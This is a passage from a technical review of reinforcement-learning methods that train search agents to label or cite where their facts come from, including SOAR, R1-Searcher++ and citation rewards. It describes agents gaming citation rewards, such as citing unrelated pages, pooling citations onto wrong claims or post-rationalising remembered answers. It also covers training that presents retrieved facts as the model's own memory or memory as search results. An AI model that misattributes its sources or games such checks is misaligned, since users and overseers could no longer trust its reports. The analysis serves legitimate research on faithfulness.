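R = answer + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × match

Each term is 1 if the rollout passes the test and 0 if it fails. The match test checks whether the answer agrees with the text from the declared source. Before normalisation, a correct answer in the right format earns 1.3 with a match and 1.2 without one. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.3 with a match and 0.2 without one.

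The question about which of two films came out first shows how this can help. The SOAR agent recalled the same false date, 1978, that the Search-R1 agent had given, but the date appeared under "internal" and the agent decided to check it. A second search returned the correct year, 2002, and the agent answered correctly.

SOAR also improved accuracy. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 41.4 per cent exact matches over seven question sets, compared with 37.2 for Search-R1 and 38.6 for AutoRefine, the best of the rival methods. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SOAR averaged 44.8 per cent, Search-R1 41.5 and AutoRefine 42.5. IKEA scored slightly higher than SOAR on Natural Questions at both sizes. With live web search, the larger SOAR agent scored 25.2 per cent on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information across websites, compared with 21.1 for Search-R1.

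The gain is probably not just random variation between test runs, although the paper's check on this appears to contain a mistake. Its row for SOAR repeats the scores of a variant that used Claude Opus 4.8 for the match test. The standard version averaged 41.6 per cent over four runs, still well above Search-R1's 37.1.

### What the match test misses

An answer that appears in both sources matches either declaration. Suppose a SOAR agent recalls that France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase in Paris, and the retriever also returns a page that names Paris. The agent receives the match reward whether it declares "internal" or "external", and the program can't determine which source influenced the answer. Post-rationalised citations are hard to detect for the same reason.

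The declaration also has to cover the whole answer, even when the agent combined several facts. In the film question, the first search returned a passage with the title and date of *Ek Ladka Ek Ladki*. The agent could have compared that date with a correctly remembered date for the other film. Half its evidence would then have come from memory, but it could still have declared "external" and passed because the correct title was in the retrieved text.

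By default, the program uses exact matching, which works poorly for yes-or-no questions because a passage can establish that two film directors were both American without containing the word "yes". Claude Opus 4.8 could handle such cases better, but using it as the checker raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points. The comparison doesn't include fabrication rates, so a better checker might still have made the declarations more truthful.

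### Does fabrication really fall to 4 per cent?

The table gives the share of rollouts in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge, found evidence fabrication. All three agents have 3 billion parameters.

| Agent | Correct answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) | All answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 7.57 | 24.14 | 16.08 |
| SOAR without the match reward | 2.75 | 10.79 | 6.75 |
| SOAR | 1.34 | 6.92 | 4.05 |

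The judge checks whether the agent's reasoning or answer depends on facts in the information block. Search-R1's block contains only retrieved text, while SOAR's also contains the model's list of remembered facts. The paper doesn't mention removing that list before judging. If it was left in, the same use of memory could count as fabrication for Search-R1 and as grounded reasoning for SOAR.

On the film question, if the SOAR agent had accepted its false date of 1978 and answered wrongly, the judge could have passed the rollout because "1978" was in the block. The Search-R1 agent relied on the same false memory, but its block didn't contain the date.

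This could account for much of the reported improvement. Suppose both agents rely on remembered facts in 16 per cent of rollouts, and SOAR's list contains those facts three quarters of the time. The judge's measured rate for SOAR would then be 4 per cent, even though SOAR used memory just as often as the other agent. The true effect could be much larger than in this example, since the SOAR agent also learned to search more during training.

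More than three quarters of the reduction appears with the new workflow and its labelled sources, before the match reward is added. This workflow also puts remembered text into the block. The researchers nevertheless call the reward the main reason for the agent's faithfulness. The drop from 6.75 to 4.05 per cent is better evidence for the reward, because both versions of SOAR have the same kind of block. But the reward may have taught the agent to choose answers from its own list.

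Researchers could settle much of this by deleting the "internal" text from the finished rollouts and judging them again. Whatever the result, a visible label has some value, because showing that an answer relies on memory is less misleading than attributing the same memory to a search result.

### R1-Searcher++ and the facts that lose their source

Song and colleagues let the model choose at each step between answering part of the question from memory, inside one pair of tags, and writing a search query inside another. A third pair holds the search results. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 805 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning on about 8,100 questions.

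One of their examples uses the Citibank question from the SSRL transcripts. The model searches for the year Citibank was founded, then uses memory to name the president in 1812. The source of that second step was unclear in the SSRL transcript, but here the tags identify it as memory, provided the model used them accurately.

The tags don't make the memories accurate. Another example asks whether *Miller v. California* or *Gates v. Collier* came to court first. The model recalls that the courts decided *Miller* in 1968 and *Gates* in 1972, so it answers *Miller*, which matches the reference answer. But the Supreme Court decided *Miller* in 1973, and with that date the model's comparison would have put *Gates* first. Because the false date is inside the memory tags, a reader at least knows to be suspicious of it.

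The bonus for fewer searches strongly favours answering from memory. The correct rollout with the fewest searches gets a bonus of twice the variance in the number of searches, capped at 2. If four correct rollouts used 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches, the variance is 0.5 and the bonus is 1, so the rollout with no searches earns 2 points and the others earn 1 each.

A judge model marked 55.2 per cent of the new agent's answers correct on average across four sets of multi-step questions, compared with 52.9 per cent for an earlier version, R1-Searcher, and 48.6 per cent for Search-R1. The new agent averaged 1.61 searches per question, compared with 2.30 for R1-Searcher and 3.42 for Search-R1. But R1-Searcher scored higher than the new agent on three of the four sets when answers were graded by word overlap with the reference answers. Song and colleagues don't report how often the tags correctly identified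 the source of a fact.

Another part of the training removes any sign of where the information came from. When a rollout succeeds, a second model receives the documents retrieved in it and writes a new solution that presents their contents as memory. The prompt describes the documents as part of the model's own knowledge and calls any hint that someone supplied them a "critical failure". The search agent then learns from these rewritten solutions.

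SSRL presents memory as search results, and this step does the reverse. The information mask excludes the retrieved documents from the reinforcement learning loss, but the rewriting brings their facts back into training without their sources. If the agent learns a fact this way, it can later truthfully label the fact "internal", but it has no record of the page that supplied it.

Removing the rewriting step lowered the score from 59.2 to 57.2 per cent on Bamboogle, a difference of only two or three answers, and from 32.8 to 29.4 per cent on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. Song and colleagues justify the step by assuming that retrieved knowledge is entirely correct, which would be risky on the open web. Keeping a document identifier in the rewritten text, as in the experiments on source-aware training, might preserve some of the benefit without losing the source.

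### Rewards for citations that match retrieved pages

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for supporting each step of its answer. A language model first breaks the question into separate statements. For the Citibank question, these might be that the bank was founded in a certain year and that a certain person was president that year. The agent's final response has to fill in the missing details and cite its sources.

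Software then looks up each cited address in the record of the agent's own search results and page visits, and a judge model checks whether the recorded text supports the statements. An invented address contributes no text, so it can't help the agent earn the reward. Finally, the supported statements must connect to the answer.

Only rollouts with a correct answer can earn the citation reward, which makes up 0.3 of the maximum reward of 1. A correct answer earns 0.7 if none of its statements are supported and 1 if it is the best-supported correct answer in its group. When the researchers also rewarded citations in wrong answers, some of those answers received positive advantages and performance fell sharply.

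The table compares three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen agent. The support figures come from a subset of BrowseComp questions with an average of 10.1 statements each.

| Training | BrowseComp score (%) | Statements supported by cited pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 6.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 18.9 | 5.3 |
| Outcome and citation rewards | 24.8 | 6.6 |

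The drop from 6.2 to 5.3 is some of the best evidence that an outcome reward can weaken support, because 6.2 was measured before reinforcement learning. *SOAR* has no such baseline. The citation reward more than reversed the drop, although about a third of the statements still lacked support. Some improvement on this measure was likely, because the training rewarded the same kind of support.

Zhang and colleagues also found ways agents could exploit the reward. Without the connection check, agents found people or places that satisfied individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer. The software reads at most 20 addresses per response, so agents can't collect rewards by citing huge numbers of pages. But it pools the text of all cited pages before judging it, so an agent can attach a citation to the wrong claim without losing reward.

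*DR Tulu* (2025) applies a stricter version to long reports by judging each claim against the extracts cited for it. Its reward is

0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that exist

The claim score combines how well the extracts support the claim with whether they are relevant. If every ID in a report is real but none of the extracts supports its claim, the report still earns 0.4. A separate format reward gives 0.3 for including at least one citation, whatever it refers to, and a search reward gives full marks for any three non-empty queries.

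Even when a judge checks whether the evidence supports a claim, remembered details can pass. *DeepRubric*, which uses the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights, tells its judge to rate a claim "fully supported" if most of the information in it agrees with the extract. If an extract names Röntgen and gives the year of his prize, and the agent adds the reason from memory, the judge could rate the whole sentence as fully supported.

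The evidence that this reward helps is weak. The researchers branched one training run into versions with and without the citation reward, and the two performed about equally well. They conclude that another part of the reward, which scores reports against a changing list of criteria, produced most of the improvement. The agent had already learned to cite from example reports, so the citation reward may have had little left to improve.

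Both methods reward an agent when the source it cites supports its answer, whether or not the answer came from that source. An agent can remember an answer, search for a page that agrees with it, and cite that page for full credit. This is still better than inventing a source, and the search may show that the remembered answer is false.

### How much extra work the checks require

Labelling memory adds relatively few tokens to each turn. *SOAR* produces an average of 431 tokens per turn, about 6 per cent more than Search-R1. That figure doesn't include the tokens used in extra turns, and the agent learned to search more often during training, reaching about 1.6 searches per question.

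Judging citations takes more compute, because another model has to read the cited text. Zhang and colleagues trained on 2,234 questions three times, with eight attempts per question each time, or about 54,000 rollouts in total. Their agent also used more tools as training went on. Judging citations seems to help more when the agent can handle more text in one rollout. When the researchers doubled that limit, the 30-billion-parameter agent's average lead over outcome-only training rose from 2.6 to 6.0 points.

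The human check of their judge was much smaller, covering 164 statements from only ten rollouts. Reviewers agreed with 95.1 per cent of the judge's decisions. If the judge consistently misjudges some kind of statement, training can teach an agent to exploit that error many thousands of times.

If only the search tool can write to the information block, all text in that block comes from outside the model. Enforcing this rule requires no judge and almost no extra computation, but it can't show whether the agent used the results.

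### Calling self-search recall

A developer could keep most of SSRL's training but stop labeling the model's memories as search results. The prompt would ask the model to write what it remembers between recall tags. The information block would remain reserved for a search tool, which the developer could connect later.

Training with recall tags would remove the instruction to present memory as search results, but it might also remove some of the benefit. *Beyond Reasoning* describes earlier research in which the right prompt helps a model reach facts that a direct question misses. Imitating search results may work in the same way. SSRL models might also make better use of real search because they have practised reading an information block, which a model trained with recall tags would not have done.

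*Beyond Reasoning* is close to this idea because it uses reinforcement learning to improve recall directly. *SOAR* and *R1-Searcher++* also label remembered text, but they don't compare that label with a search-results label in otherwise identical training, so their results can't show whether the block's name affects how a model describes its sources.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same Llama model with SSRL's questions, reward and information mask, with one copy writing search results and the other writing recollections. The researchers would then give both copies the same real passages, some of which lacked the answer, and count how often each copy credited a remembered fact to the passages. They would also need to check the recall block for phrases such as "according to Wikipedia", because a model can invent a source however the block is labelled.
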